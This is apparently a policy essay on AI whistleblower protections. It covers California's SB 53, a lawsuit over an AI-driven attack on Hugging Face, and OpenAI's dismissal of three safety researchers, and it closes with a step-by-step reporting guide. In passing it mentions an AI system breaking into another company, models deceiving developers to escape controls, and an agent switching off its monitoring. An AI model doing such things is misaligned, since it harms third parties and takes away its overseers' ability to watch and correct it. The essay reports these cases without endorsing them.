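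SB 53's definitions matter more than its deadlines, because an AI system can break into another company without clearly triggering California's main duty to report. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) summarises a *catastrophic risk* under the law as one involving a threat to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused none of these. It would count only under the category for models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue about whether it fits.

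The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, and it exempts much of the research and testing done before then. California does require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. But those assessments go to the state's emergency office, and California exempts them from its public-records law.

Neither state law covers brain implants. American device rules require a trial's sponsor to report unexpected serious harm to the FDA and the ethics committees within ten working days of learning about it. The FDA generally won't confirm that an application for such a trial exists unless the company has made it public. These rules explain how the FDA reportedly knew about Neuralink's retracting threads when outside surgeons did not.

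In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under older laws. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and public nuisance over the Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state's claim that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major laboratory has the same problem. No court has tested the allegations yet, but a lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents, which may reveal more than SB 53's incident reports would have.

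### A secret federal framework and a voluntary accord

According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the federal government assesses frontier models under a secret security framework that determines which ones companies can release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September 2026 the government handed over 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, could learn little from them except that two senior science and technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

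Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, argues that secret criteria invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. She has the better case on the criteria themselves. The government has good reason to hide test questions and the methods of attack its testers find, but an attacker would learn very little from a rule such as "a model fails if it can complete this kind of attack without help". Outsiders who can't see the rules can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike. A judge in a records case can read the unredacted pages in private, so the court may at least determine whether the government had grounds for each redaction.

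Six technology companies signed the White House Accord in September. The accord is public and calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that President Trump called the voluntary pledge "morally binding". The companies still have to settle most of the difficult points: who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may publish, what happens to a company that breaks the pledge, and whether employees may speak to the auditor without permission.

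A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. If a company tells customers that it follows the accord but doesn't, a state could call that deceptive, much as California does with OpenAI's other safety promises. Someone, probably an employee, would first have to discover the breach.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Within days of signing the accord, OpenAI was defending its decision to fire three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

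The Journal's fullest account, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, starts with a dispute about model design. Balesni and Korbak wanted AI companies to keep models' chains of thought readable so that people could catch the models misbehaving. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal on this, and Balesni later wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

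On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff suspected that Greenblatt was the source, asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

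| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | Balesni says they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | They broke clear rules on sensitive information, and safety concerns played no part |
| What about the contact with outsiders? | It was part of their work, and they discussed it with executives and board members | Some of it went through channels that the company had not approved |
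| What about the disappearing messages? | Ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley | Not approved, but not the only reason |
| What about the executive's email? | Wang says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |
| Did OpenAI explain the decision? | Nobody gave them written details | The breach of trust went beyond what their letter describes |

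Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

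The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have found something serious that it can't describe without revealing a secret or defaming a former employee. But although OpenAI says there was a breach beyond what the letter describes, its statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, doesn't specify the breach, so the claim can't be checked. If the chats were innocent, the disappearing messages have likewise left the researchers without the best evidence of it.

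OpenAI could have an outside lawyer, accepted by both sides, review the file and publish only whether the researchers disclosed something that a reasonable employee would have known was forbidden. The lawyer could do this without describing any model. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives have asked for more. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that in a letter of 29 October they asked what the researchers shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information.

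The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation, whatever the reason for them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. In their letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. Publishing those rules would be an easy way to show that it does, and would matter more than another statement that employees are free to disagree.

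### Would whistleblower law have protected them?

OpenAI is based in California, so SB 53 is the obvious law to test the dismissals against. It forbids companies from punishing a *covered employee* for certain reports if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

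SB 53 probably covered Korbak and Balesni, since they had investigated the most serious incident in the company's history. Wang's case is less certain because she managed programmes, although a court might decide that managing safety work is enough. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who found the same problem might have no claim under SB 53.

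According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*, SB 53 protects disclosures to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and internal compliance officers. That list does not include an evaluator such as METR or a researcher at Redwood. If OpenAI fired Korbak purely for what he told METR, SB 53 probably would not protect him. The law also covers reports to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem, so what he and Balesni told executives or board members is more likely to be protected.

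*Was the danger serious and specific enough?* The researchers feared that new designs would make advanced models harder to monitor, which could contribute to a catastrophe. But a company would argue that a worry about the direction of research isn't specific and doesn't concern anything the company has done yet. A warning that a particular model had disabled its monitoring would be much stronger.

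California's law helps dismissed employees prove why they were fired. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would therefore have to produce the evidence it has so far only alluded to. An employee who wins can also recover her lawyers' fees.

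The researchers' best claim would therefore be about their internal warnings, although the public argument has mostly been about METR. AI companies now promise outside evaluators wide access, but an employee who speaks frankly to an evaluator has less legal protection than one who writes to a government official, and the evaluator's contract doesn't protect her either. Legislators could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients.

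SB 53 requires better internal channels for reporting concerns. According to Greenberg Traurig (2025), companies must tell staff about their rights every year, and large developers must let covered employees report anonymously. Someone who reports a concern must get monthly updates, and officers and directors must get quarterly summaries, which make it harder for a director to claim later that she wasn't told.

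New York's RAISE Act has no comparable section, but the state's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if they are not AI specialists. The EU's whistleblower rules now cover breaches of the AI Act. They protect people who report to the authorities and, in some cases, people who go public, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

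The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws fall short because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worry AI researchers come from legal conduct. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who was leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down in response to press coverage rather than a legal requirement.

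Other disputes show how hard retaliation is to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a similar claim by an engineer against Elon Musk's AI company. An employer can nearly always find a rule that an employee who handled sensitive files every day has broken, so the burden of proof matters as much as which topics the law protects.

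Scher suggests going further and paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A reward would help someone who expects never to work in the industry again. Rewards would also attract weak or malicious claims, so the government should pay only when a report leads to a proven violation, as the SEC does.

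### If you believe that secrecy is hiding a danger

An employee in this position should usually take the steps below in order. She can skip ahead if people are in immediate danger, or if reporting internally would give someone time to destroy the evidence.

1. **Write down the danger in plain words.** Say what could happen, to whom, how soon, and what you have seen yourself. Leave out the instructions for causing it. "The monitoring was off for three weeks" is a warning that you can give to many more people than the method an agent used to turn it off.
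2. **Work out what kind of secret it is.** A trade secret, a patient's brain recording and a classified document fall under different laws. If any of it is classified, use only the official channels for classified complaints, such as an inspector general, because the protections for AI employees don't allow you to give classified information to an evaluator or a journalist.
3. **See a lawyer of your own before you collect anything.** Use a personal device. The company's lawyers work for the company. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets you show trade secrets to a lawyer in confidence, if your only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. It doesn't cover a worry about something legal, so describe the problem in general terms until she has advised you.
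4. **Keep records, but don't take files in bulk.** Note dates, document titles and who was present. Copying thousands of files gives the company a separate reason to fire you. Don't set messages about the problem to disappear, because you may need them.
5. **Get permission in writing before you talk to an outside evaluator.** Ask which subjects, people and apps are allowed. If you are already working with one, ask your manager to confirm the arrangement by email. Verbal approval is hard to prove after a dispute begins.
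6. **Report it internally, in writing.** Use the anonymous channel if you have one, and say which law or safety commitment you think the company is breaking. Ask for a reply by a definite date. If your own managers are the problem, write to the board's safety committee.
7. **Go to a public authority if the company doesn't act.** In California the Attorney General is the safest choice for a covered employee. The state's emergency office also takes incident reports from the public, but it isn't on SB 53's list of protected recipients. For an implant, go to the FDA or the ethics committee that approved the trial. In Europe, go to the AI Office or a national regulator.
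8. **Go to the press or the public last.** American law protects this step least. If you take it, describe the danger and the company's response to your reports, and leave out the code, the weights, patients' names and any working method of attack.
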